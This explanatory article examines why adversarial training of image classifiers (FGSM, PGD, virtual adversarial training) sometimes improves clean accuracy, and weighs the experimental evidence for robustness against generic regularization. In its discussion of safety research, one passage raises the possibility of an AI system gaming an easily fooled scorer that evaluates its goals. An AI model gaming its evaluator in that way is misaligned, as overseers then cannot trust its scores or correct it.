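# Adversarial training as a regularizer: when it improves ordinary accuracy, and why

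## What are adversarial training and regularization?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs altered slightly to raise the model's error. Most researchers use it as a defence, since it makes the model harder to fool with such inputs later. Regularization is anything added to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The two subjects overlap because adversarial training sometimes lowers a model's error on unaltered inputs as well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported this result for a network that classified handwritten digits. Such a gain could come from the model's new resistance to attack, or from the same source as the gain from any other regularizer.

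### Overfitting and two ways to limit it

Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called parameters or weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are on examples with known answers. The goal, however, is a low error on examples that were not used in training. A model overfits when it fits accidental patterns in the training examples that new examples do not share.

Suppose a spring stretches exactly one centimetre per kilogram, and a student with an unsteady ruler reads 0.1, 0.9, 2.2 and 2.8 centimetres for loads of 0, 1, 2 and 3 kilograms. The least-squares line misses these readings by up to 0.23 centimetres. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, one for each reading, so it can pass through all of them. For a load of 4 kilograms, the line predicts 3.85 centimetres and the cubic predicts 1.5, while the correct value is 4. The cubic's prediction is worse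 because the curve fits the student's measurement errors as well as the behaviour of the spring.

Neural networks have far more parameters than a cubic. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) called overfitting a serious problem for large networks, and one network they trained had more than 65 million parameters for 60,000 training images. When training data are limited, many of the relationships a network learns come from sampling noise, so they hold in the training set but fail on test data, even if both sets come from the same source. Collecting more data is the most direct remedy, because the noise averages out. When that isn't possible, people use regularizers. A simple one is early stopping, which ends training once the error on a held-out set of examples starts to rise.

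Weight decay adds a charge for large weights to the loss:

total loss = L(θ) + λ · (sum of the squared weights)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, L for the ordinary loss and λ for the strength of the penalty. The method is called weight decay because each training step shrinks every weight by a small fraction unless the gradient of L offsets the shrinkage. This version is L2 weight decay. L1 weight decay penalizes the absolute values of the weights instead, and tends to drive many of them to zero. In the spring example, a penalty on the coefficients of the squared and cubed terms would pull the curve back towards the straight line.

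Each time a network processes a training example, dropout keeps each unit with probability p and otherwise removes it and its connections for that step. A p of 0.5 is common for hidden units, while p for inputs is usually closer to 1. At test time all the units are present, and their outgoing weights are multiplied by p so that each unit's expected effect on the next layer stays the same. Because any of a unit's neighbours may be missing during training, the unit has to be useful by itself, which makes elaborate combinations that suit only the training set less likely to form. Srivastava and colleagues also interpret dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, and the full network at test time approximates the average of their predictions.

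Too much regularization causes underfitting, which means the model misses the real trend. If λ were set too high, even the straight line through the spring readings would flatten out and miss the trend in the data. A regularizer therefore helps only while overfitting is a larger problem than underfitting.

Dropout deletes units at random to lower the network's average loss over deletions. Srivastava and colleagues contrasted this with earlier proposals in which an adversary picks the units to delete. Adversarial training also uses worst-case damage instead of random damage, but usually applies it to the input.

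### Adversarial examples and how to train on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small to see. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. A value of ε means little without a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the max norm, the size is the largest shift in any single coordinate. Under the L2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts.

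Epsilon values under different norms are not comparable. For an image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a max-norm budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.1, a change with an L2 length of 2.8. An L2 budget of 2.8 permits the same change, but it also lets the attacker turn seven pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the harm done by tiny changes to an input as the sum of many small effects. A linear model multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can shift every coordinate by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, so that every shift raises the sum. With n coordinates and weights of average size m, the sum rises by ε·m·n. For 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, it rises by 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more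 than a tenth of its range. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train.

The same reasoning gave them a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The method starts from an input x with correct label y, determines whether raising or lowering each coordinate would increase the loss, and moves every coordinate by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. Each adversarial example requires only one gradient, ∇ₓ L, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradient with respect to the weights in ordinary training.

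A single long step can miss the worst point, since the direction that raises the loss may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and looks again after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, and α is the step size. Π is a projection that brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Under the max norm, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points inside the budget and proposed it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone.

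They also wrote down what adversarial training is trying to achieve. Their min-max objective is:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance every δ whose max norm is at most ε. The inner maximum finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most, and the outer minimum chooses weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. Each round of training attacks a batch of examples using the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered batch. The next round needs new attacks because the weights have changed. In practice, these attacks only approximate the inner maximum. FGSM uses one extra gradient computation to get a rough answer, and PGD with ten steps uses ten to get a better one. Some versions train only on altered inputs, while others, including the one Goodfellow and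 colleagues used, train on a weighted mixture of the losses on the original and altered inputs.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed them within a stated limit. If a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 50 of those 95, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 45%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy if the attacker is allowed to leave inputs unchanged. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack, because a weak attack misses some errors that a stronger one would find and so overstates the model's robustness.

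The min-max objective targets the worst-case loss, and lowering that loss does not guarantee better clean accuracy. An attacker may leave the input unaltered, so the worst-case loss is always at least as large as the clean loss, and lowering it lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. But ordinary training minimizes the clean loss directly, so adversarial training may seem like wasted effort when clean accuracy is the only goal.

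Other ways of enlarging a training set add inputs like those in the test set. For example, people often add shifted copies of their images because the test set will contain off-centre objects too. Adversarial inputs are unlikely to occur naturally, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, so if training on them raises clean accuracy, there must be another explanation.

### Two explanations and what they predict

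According to the robustness explanation, clean accuracy rises because the model has become insensitive to worst-case changes. If a tiny, well-chosen change to an input can flip its prediction, the model must be relying on patterns that have little to do with the true label. Training against such changes forces it to drop those patterns, and the ones it keeps work better on new inputs. According to the generic-regularization explanation, adversarial training reduces overfitting by making the training set harder to fit closely, and dropout or weight decay would help as much.

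One way to test the two explanations is to train the same network with perturbations of the same size in random directions. In the linear example above, if the weights are all equally large, random shifts of 0.1 per pixel typically move the sum by about 0.28, against 7.84 for the worst case, because most of the small effects cancel. Training on such noise does little to make a model robust to worst cases, so the robustness explanation predicts little or no gain from it. The generic explanation predicts that noise should recover most of the gain, at least once its size is tuned. Success with noise of equal size would therefore be strong evidence against the robustness explanation, but failure is only modest evidence for it, because noise of that size may be too weak to regularize anything.

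Dataset size also matters. Sampling noise shrinks as the dataset grows, which leaves less overfitting for a regularizer to remove. If the generic explanation is right, the gain should therefore fade on large datasets, and it may become a loss because the regularizer still restricts the model. The robustness explanation predicts a more lasting gain, because even a large set of ordinary examples contains hardly any worst-case ones.

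A network with well-tuned weight decay and dropout already overfits less, so adversarial training should add little if it is just another regularizer. But Goodfellow and colleagues held that dropout, pretraining and averaging over several models do little to protect a network against adversarial examples. If they are right, and if robustness is what raises clean accuracy, adversarial training should keep most of its gain when added to the usual methods. Measuring that gain would not fully separate these explanations, because ordinary regularizers can also add to one another. Srivastava and colleagues got their best results with dropout by combining it with a cap on the size of the weights.

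The most direct evidence would come from measuring clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in the same models. If the robustness explanation is right, the two should rise together, so a model whose clean accuracy has improved while attacks defeat it as easily as before is a counterexample. Such a model is consistent with the generic explanation. However, an attack with too large a budget might miss robustness to smaller changes, so a study of gains without robustness needs to report results at several budgets.

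Both explanations may be partly right. Adversarial training could regularize a model by making it insensitive to small changes in its input. The remaining question would be whether those changes have to be the worst-case ones.

The reason adversarial training sometimes improves clean accuracy matters to people who ask whether robustness research advances safety, general capability or both. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, count adversarial robustness as safety research, partly because one AI system may come to pursue goals that another one scores, and could game a scorer that is easy to fool. They also warn that work on a safety measure can raise general capability, such as accuracy on typical tasks, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. Since greater capability can help or harm safety, they ask researchers to measure both, for example by reporting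 robust accuracy together with accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. A gain in clean accuracy from adversarial training is one such side effect. If robustness causes the gain, improving safety also improves capability. If generic regularization causes it, a developer could get the gain from dropout without making the model robust. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, present verbal arguments on each side. Robustness might be separate from capability, just as resistance to poison does not make a person cleverer. Or a robust model might have better internal representations and so generalize better, which is close to what capability means. They distrust such arguments and conclude that the answer depends on which benchmark one uses. Whether robustness counts as safety research also has practical consequences because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025)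 argue in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundary of the field influences which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult.

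## What did the first experiments show?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained on adversarial examples a year before Goodfellow and colleagues did. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), named such inputs and suggested feeding them back into training. They had noticed that images altered to fool one network also raised the error of others, even one trained on a separate half of the data. They took this as a sign that the weakness was not just overfitting to one training set, and that correcting it might also improve accuracy on new images.

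Szegedy and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a 1% test error rate means 100 wrong digits. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units gets about 160 digits wrong with weight decay alone, and carefully applied dropout reduces that to about 130. They got it below 120 with weight decay and adversarial examples, but no dropout.

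Szegedy and colleagues saw that first gain only when they perturbed each layer's outputs, not the images, and trained all the layers above on the result. They kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer and continually replaced part of it. The examples made for higher layers seemed much more useful than those made for the input. The researchers called these experiments preliminary and planned a systematic comparison.

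The attack was too slow for much more than that. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l, by solving

minimize over r: c · |r| + L(θ, x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the prediction towards the wrong label. L-BFGS, the solver, needs many gradient computations for each value of c, and the team also had to search over c. This produces one adversarial example for one image, and the example becomes outdated as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this amount of computation was partly why nobody had yet shown adversarial training improving on dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark. Their fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation, so they could make new adversarial examples at every training step.

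### Ten digits, then thirty-six

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote their mixture of clean and adversarial losses as

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x_adv, y)

They set α to 0.5, which gives the original and the altered image equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. They reported good results with an ε of 0.25, which lets each pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. That is a large change, but almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or background, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

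The network had 240 maxout units per layer, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and it already used dropout. Adversarial training lowered its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or from 94 wrong digits to 84.

They then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, it overfitted slightly and got 1.14% of the test digits wrong. With adversarial training, four runs from different random seeds ended at 0.77% and a fifth at 0.83%. The average was 0.782%, or about 78 wrong digits instead of 114. This was nominally the best published result on the permutation-invariant version of MNIST, which excludes convolutional networks because they depend on knowing which pixels are neighbours. Srivastava and colleagues had reached 0.79%, about one more wrong digit, by combining dropout with a deep Boltzmann machine, a model that first learns the structure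 of the images without labels. Goodfellow and colleagues called the two results statistically indistinguishable.

The first of their own comparisons is fragile for the same reason. A network with a true error rate of 0.94% would misclassify about 94 digits in a fresh test set of 10,000, give or take ten, and the reported gain is ten digits. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the paper does not report how many digits they classified differently. The larger network's gain of 36 digits is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since the five adversarial runs differed by only six digits.

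### Network size, stopping and the missing number

Size alone cannot explain the 0.782% error rate, because under ordinary training the larger network misclassified 20 more digits than the smaller one. The larger size did increase the gain from adversarial training. The generic-regularization explanation predicts this, since a network that overfits more has more to gain from any regularizer. The robustness explanation can also account for it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial training is clearly useful only when a model has the capacity to learn to resist the attack, and 1,600 units per layer provide more capacity than 240.

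The change in stopping rule is a more awkward confound. The original maxout recipe ended training once the error on held-out validation images had not fallen for 100 passes through the data. In the larger, adversarially trained network, that error leveled off and improved very slowly, but the error on adversarially altered validation images did not level off. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the adversarial validation error to choose the number of passes, then retrained on all 60,000 images. They did not report results for the ordinary network with the same number of passes, or for the adversarially trained one under the old rule. The new rule may account for some of the 36 digits, but it is unlikely to account for all of them, because longer ordinary training would more likely hurt than help a network that already overfits.

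They also ran the control that matters most for choosing between the two explanations, which was to train maxout networks on images with random noise. For one network, the noise added or subtracted ε at random at each pixel. For the other, it shifted each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM adversarial examples, respectively, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% for the adversarially trained one. Training with noise therefore provided almost no robustness.

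But those are error rates on adversarial examples. The paper doesn't report the clean error of the noise-trained networks. Goodfellow and colleagues presumably looked at it, since their closing summary lists noise among the simpler regularizers that failed to reproduce the effect. Without the number, nobody can tell whether noise gave no gain or most of the gain, or whether another noise level would have done better. In a related experiment in the appendix, they trained a maxout network to reject images of pure Gaussian noise. It learned to do so perfectly, with no significant reduction in its test error, but this doesn't answer the question because the noise replaced the digits instead of being added to them.

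The other failed control was L1 weight decay, which they chose because adversarial training of a linear classifier resembles it. They applied it to the first layer of maxout networks. A coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε that worked for adversarial training, was too large and left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but had no regularization benefit. This is decent evidence that adversarial training is not just a form of L1 weight decay, but little evidence about regularizers in general. The paper again reports no clean test error for these networks.

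Goodfellow and colleagues also found a much weaker regularizing effect when they replaced the worst-case perturbation, which uses the sign of the gradient, with a small rotation of the input or with the scaled gradient itself. They gave no figures for this result either. They suggested that such examples may be easier for the network to solve. If so, the difficulty of the examples contributes to the gain.

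### Adversarial training without dropout

The 2014 networks combined adversarial training with dropout, so their results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) removed dropout, weight decay and early stopping, and trained only on altered images. Each step generated FGSM examples with an ε of 0.08, then did an ordinary update on them. The extra forward and backward pass added roughly 70% to the computing time of an epoch (one pass through the training set). The networks still reached zero error on the unaltered training images, which they had never seen.

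On MNIST, the error of a network with logistic units was 0.95% with adversarial training, compared with 1.60% without it. For a network with rectified linear units (ReLU, which output zero for any negative input), the error was 0.78%, compared with 1.40%. That would be 65 and 62 more digits classified correctly, far more than the ten-digit gain that started the subject. However, Nøkland took both baselines from papers published by others in 2003 and 2013, so the differences also include the effects of any other changes in the training recipe. The logistic comparison also uses 1,200 units per layer for the adversarially trained network and 800 for the baseline. With 800 units, the adversarially trained network had an error of 1.00%. Nøkland also used the test set for the initial experiments before switching to a validation set, and using the test set this way tends to make results look better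 than they are.

The comparisons on CIFAR-10 are cleaner because Nøkland trained all the networks being compared. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The outcome depended on the network and on whether Nøkland whitened the images, removing the correlations between pixels, or only standardized the dataset's overall brightness and contrast.

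| Network and preparation | Ordinary | Dropout | Adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, whitened | 14.50% | 12.97% | 13.62% | 12.55% |
| Convolutional, standardized | 15.65% | 15.95% | 17.09% | 16.00% |
| Fully connected, standardized | 40.57% | 39.51% | 38.87% | 39.00% |

In the convolutional network with standardized images, adversarial training at an ε of only 0.01 added 144 test errors, an early case of a loss in clean accuracy. Dropout also hurt this network slightly. With whitened images, both methods helped. Together they removed 195 errors, compared with 153 for dropout alone and 88 for adversarial training alone, so their gains partly overlap. In the fully connected network, adding dropout to adversarial training gave no further improvement. These results look more like two regularizers reducing the same overfitting than like a separate benefit from robustness.

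Nøkland suggested that the gain came from wider margins between training images and the boundaries that separate classes. A network can classify a training image correctly even when a boundary is very close to it. FGSM moves the image roughly towards the nearest boundary, and when the network learns to classify the moved image correctly, it pushes that boundary away. The next time the network trains on the image, another boundary may be the nearest, and the network pushes that one away in turn. Random noise would push on the boundaries in every direction at once. Nøkland argued that, because a network has limited capacity, this could limit the margin where it is thinnest. The explanation is plausible, but Nøkland called it speculation and did not run a control experiment with random noise.

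### Virtual adversarial training

FGSM needs the correct label because it raises the loss measured against that label. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) removed this requirement by penalizing a model for changing its prediction when the input changes slightly, whether or not the prediction was right.

A classifier gives a probability to each possible label. To measure how far a perturbation moves these probabilities, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

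KL(p, q) = sum over labels y of p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a network gives a digit a 90% probability of being a 3 and 10% of being a 7. If a small change to the image shifts these to 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.011. If it instead shifts them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23, or roughly twenty times as much.

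Write D(r) for the divergence between the model's prediction at x and its prediction at x + r. Virtual adversarial training minimizes

L(θ) + λ · average over x of the maximum of D(r) over all r with L2 length at most ε

The method is called "virtual" because it uses the model's current prediction in place of the label. Miyato and colleagues fixed λ at 1 in all these experiments and tuned only ε.

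The maximization needs a trick. FGSM follows the gradient at the unaltered input, but here that gradient is zero. D(0) is the divergence between a prediction and itself, the lowest value D can take, so D is flat at that point in every direction. The curvature still differs between directions, and for small r

D(r) ≈ ½ · rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. The perturbation of length ε that raises this expression most points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive. For an MNIST digit, H has 784 rows and 784 columns, and the cost of finding its eigenvectors exactly grows with the cube of that number. Doing this for each image at each training step is out of the question.

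Miyato and colleagues used power iteration instead:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Multiply d by H and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Repeat the second step if more precision is necessary, then multiply by ε to get r.

Multiplying d by H stretches its component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so d turns toward the most sensitive direction. For example, if there are two directions with eigenvalues 10 and 1, and the random start has equal parts of each, (0.71, 0.71), one multiplication gives (7.1, 0.71). Rescaling to length 1 gives (0.995, 0.0995), which points almost exactly along the sensitive direction.

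The algorithm doesn't have to build H, because one backpropagation replaces the matrix multiplication. The gradient of D at r = ξd, a tiny step away from the input, is approximately ξHd, and the rescaling removes the factor ξ. A single iteration was enough in practice. In a later test on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four.

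Once r is known, the training step holds r and the prediction at x fixed, and adjusts the weights to bring the prediction at x + r closer to the prediction at x. Miyato and colleagues first tried to account for how r depends on the weights, but found that ignoring this dependence gave better test results. Computing the penalty takes at most three pairs of forward and backward passes.

The penalty needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled images. An ordinary classifier with only a few labelled examples can draw its boundaries almost anywhere between them. The penalty is larger when a boundary runs close to any image, labelled or not, so boundaries tend to settle in the gaps between clusters, and images in one cluster tend to get the label of the few labelled examples among them. With 100 labelled digits and 58,900 unlabelled ones, the method got 2.33% of the MNIST test set wrong, against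 21.98% for a plain network. With 1,000 labels, the two rates were 1.36% and 7.25%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they were 24.63% and 43.21% with 1,000 labels. The plain networks learned from the labelled images alone, so these differences reflect both the regularizer and the much larger amount of data. Later work applied the method to text by perturbing the vectors that represent words.

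### Random directions as a control

Miyato and colleagues also trained the same network with the same KL penalty but with r pointing in a random direction. They reported its clean error, which the 2014 paper had not done. The comparison used all the MNIST labels and a network with four hidden layers, and the error rates are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Perturbation sizes tried | Clean test error | Wrong digits |
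|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 1.11% | 111 |
| Random direction | L2 length 5 to 15 | 0.843% | 84 |
| Adversarial, max norm | 0.05 to 0.1 per pixel | 0.788% | 79 |
| Adversarial, L2 norm | L2 length 1 to 3 | 0.708% | 71 |
| Virtual adversarial | L2 length 1 to 3 | 0.637% | 64 |

Random perturbations removed 27 errors, while the max-norm version of adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues used, removed 32. On this evidence, noise alone gave about five-sixths of the gain that made adversarial training interesting as a regularizer. It gave two-thirds of the gain from the L2 version and somewhat more than half of the gain from virtual adversarial training.

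The random perturbations were much larger than the adversarial ones. A random vector of length 10 moves a typical pixel by 0.36, while one of length 2 moves it by 0.07. The test therefore differs from a control that uses random noise of equal size, and is in one respect fairer, because it uses noise at a strength that suits it.

The most direct comparison in the table is between random and virtual adversarial perturbations, because the two methods differ only in the direction and tuned size of the perturbation. The gap between them is 20 digits, while the standard deviation between runs was about three digits for one method and five for the other, so the worst-case direction did contribute something. Comparing random perturbations with standard adversarial training is less direct, because the random method compares the prediction with the model's own output and adversarial training compares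 it with the true label.

Two years later, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reported the same MNIST error rates, rounded, so these do not count as a second confirmation. The CIFAR-10 results were new. A convolutional network already regularized with dropout misclassified 6.67% of the test images. Adding random perturbations lowered this to 6.30%, and adding virtual adversarial training instead lowered it to 5.81%. Random perturbations removed 37 errors and virtual adversarial training removed 86, so noise alone gave 43% of the improvement, a smaller share than on MNIST.

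Virtual adversarial perturbations had a larger advantage over random ones when labels were few. With 100 labelled digits, the error rate was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with virtual adversarial ones. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 1.58% and 1.27%, and the random runs varied so much that the difference could be chance. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the same small convolutional network had an error rate of 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, its error rates were 8.41% and 6.83%.

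Miyato and colleagues considered two reasons for the difference. The first is that random directions change from step to step, which makes the gradient of the penalty noisier and training less stable. On MNIST, they found that the gradient's variation, relative to the average gradient, was up to three times as large as with virtual adversarial training. The other possible reason is that the worst-case penalty concentrates on the single most sensitive direction, whereas the random penalty is spread over all directions, including many where the model was already smooth.

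They tested the first reason by averaging nine random perturbations at every update, which cuts the variation to about a third, and by tuning the weight of the random penalty. Early in training, the gradients were then no noisier than those of virtual adversarial training. The model trained with random perturbations still had higher clean error and was less robust to virtual adversarial perturbations. Variation in the gradient therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The results also fit the robustness explanation, which predicts that the more robust model will have lower clean error.

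The best MNIST result in these comparisons came from the ladder network, which learns to reconstruct clean signals inside the network from copies corrupted with random noise. Its test error was 0.57%, with seven fewer misclassified digits than virtual adversarial training. The ladder network has a special architecture, so the comparison is not controlled, but it does show that a method built on random noise could match or beat the gain from worst-case perturbations.

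### Perturbing hidden layers and dropout masks

Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbing the hidden layers helped most, but Goodfellow and colleagues found the opposite in most of their networks. The type of unit may explain the difference. Szegedy and colleagues used sigmoid units, whose output has an upper limit. Maxout units have no such limit, so a network that uses them can make its hidden activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly matters.

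Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, returned to perturbing hidden layers, with a method that needs less computation. During each backward pass, every block of the network stores the sign of the gradient that reaches it. When the next batch of images passes through the network, these stored signs are scaled and added to the hidden activations. The perturbations therefore come from different images, usually of another class, and require no extra gradient computation. Perturbing only the input with gradients from other images had a negligible effect on a trained network, but perturbing all the layers was more damaging than FGSM.

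On CIFAR-10, without dropout or other data augmentation, their ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 89.4%. Standard FGSM training on the input lowered it to 88.7%, and Nøkland had also found a drop on this dataset. Using FGSM gradients in the hidden layers raised clean accuracy to 90.9%. The stored gradients raised it to 91.2%, or 91.5% in a version that mixed the clean and perturbed losses. Under an FGSM attack with an ε of 0.1, these four networks ranked in the opposite order. The input-trained network had an accuracy of 77.1%, the network with FGSM gradients in its hidden layers had 69.9%, the stored-gradient network had 68.4%, and the mixed-loss version had 64.8%. The ordinary network fell to 34.7%.

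This fits poorly with the robustness explanation, because the most robust network was the only one of the four to lose clean accuracy. At an ε of 0.02, however, the version with stored gradients and no mixed loss was the most accurate, at just under 88%, ahead of the input-trained network at 86.4%. Robustness to very small changes may therefore have accompanied part of the gain in clean accuracy, even where robustness to large changes did not.

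The method also improved accuracy on a large dataset, ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. There it raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, from 56.1% to 59.2%. It also helped a network that already used dropout, raising its accuracy from 70.5% to 73.1% on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. It is unclear whether the directions had to be adversarial, because Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa did not train a network on random hidden-layer perturbations. They compared random and adversarial directions only by their effect on an already trained network.

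*Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2017) perturbs the dropout mask, the list of units that dropout removes, instead of the values of the hidden units. The method draws a random mask, uses one gradient to estimate how much switching each unit on or off would change the output, and flips the most damaging choices until the mask has moved a set distance from the random one. Without that limit, an adversary could disconnect a whole layer and leave nothing to train. On MNIST, the adversarial masks gave better results than a comparable method that used two random masks. Since dropout is itself a random perturbation, this comparison serves as another rough control, and like the KL experiments, it favours worst-case perturbations over random ones.

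### The same digits in 2026

MNIST has since become too easy to show whether adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, trained a convolutional network on it in several ways to test a defence that needs less computation. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 99.48%. Adversarial training gave 99.46% with 40 steps of PGD and 99.43% with three. Their own regularizer, which penalizes sensitive directions without computing input gradients, gave 99.53%, but they had chosen that model from 25 random starts because it did best on validation data. The best and worst of the four networks differed by only ten errors, and Johnson and Rim called the order inconclusive.

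The two PGD-trained networks had nevertheless become far more robust. When an attack could change each image by up to a tenth of its L2 length, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 71.5%, while theirs stayed at 93.7% and 92.8%. Their clean accuracy showed no visible gain, whereas the 2014 experiment had found a gain of 36 digits.

A convolutional network that misclassified 52 digits had less overfitting to remove than the permutation-invariant networks that misclassified 111 or 114. Johnson and Rim also trained with smaller perturbations, up to about 0.7 in L2 length. Miyato and colleagues had searched between 1 and 3, and the FGSM budget of 0.25 per pixel allowed changes of up to 7.

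## What does adversarial training penalize, mathematically?

For a linear model, we can calculate the worst perturbation exactly, and the min-max objective becomes an ordinary loss with a penalty on the weights. For a deep network, the same calculation is only approximate, but it still shows what adversarial training discourages and why random noise of the same size discourages it much less.

### An exact formula for linear regression

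A linear regression model with weights β predicts xᵀβ for an input x. Its residual on an example with target y is y − xᵀβ. When an attacker adds Δ to the input, the prediction changes by Δᵀβ. The squared loss rises most when this change is as large as possible and moves the prediction away from the target.

The dual norm of β, written ‖β‖*, is the largest value that Δᵀβ can have when Δ has size 1. Under the max norm, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full amount in the harmful direction, so the dual norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. Under the L2 norm, the most harmful shift points along β, and the dual norm is the L2 norm again. A budget of δ moves the prediction by at most δ·‖β‖*, so

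max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ of (y − (x + Δ)ᵀβ)² = (|y − xᵀβ| + δ·‖β‖*)²

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this formula. Earlier papers had derived similar forms of it.

Suppose the weights are (0.5, −0.2), the residual is 0.3 and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.1. The attacker lowers the first coordinate by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. This lowers the prediction by 0.07, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of the weights (0.7). The residual increases to 0.37, and the squared loss rises from 0.09 to 0.1369.

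Random noise that shifts each coordinate by an amount drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 moves the prediction towards the target as often as away from it, so most of the effect cancels on average. The noise adds only the variance of the prediction to the expected loss. This variance is δ²/3 times the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.00097, which brings the expected loss to 0.0910. The attacker raised the loss nearly 50 times as much with shifts from the same range.

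Expanding the square shows where the difference comes from:

(|y − xᵀβ| + δ·‖β‖*)² = (y − xᵀβ)² + 2δ·|y − xᵀβ|·‖β‖* + δ²·‖β‖*²

In the example, the middle term contributes 0.042 of the 0.0469 increase. Because of this term, adversarial training penalizes large weights more on examples that the model predicts badly. Random noise produces no such term and adds the same penalty to every example. Linear regression with fresh noise at every step is therefore, on average, exactly ridge regression (least squares with L2 weight decay).

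The middle term also makes the budget easier to choose. Lasso, which is least squares with L1 weight decay, needs a stronger penalty when the targets are noisier, so choosing the penalty well requires estimating the noise. In adversarial training, noisier targets leave larger residuals, which automatically strengthen the penalty. With p input variables and n examples, Ribeiro and colleagues proved that a max-norm budget proportional to √(log p / n) gives an error bound of the same order as lasso's when lasso's penalty is set using the true noise level. They also predicted a trait of wheat plants from clean genetic data. Adversarial training with a budget set by a similar rule did about as well as lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, which requires trying many values on held-out data.

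*Robust optimization*, the study of decisions that hold up under worst-case data, had produced several related results before adversarial examples were known. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) lists equivalences of this kind for least squares with L1 and L2 penalties. The resulting method depends on how the budget is defined. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) explains that adversarial training limits the change to each example. Limiting the change to each input variable across the whole dataset gives a different method, the square-root lasso, which also needs no estimate of the noise.

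### From an exact fit to zero weights

A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit every target exactly, and in many different ways. The fit with the smallest weights, as measured by the dual norm, is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that adversarial training returns this interpolator for every budget up to

δ̄ = 1 / (n·‖α̂‖∞)

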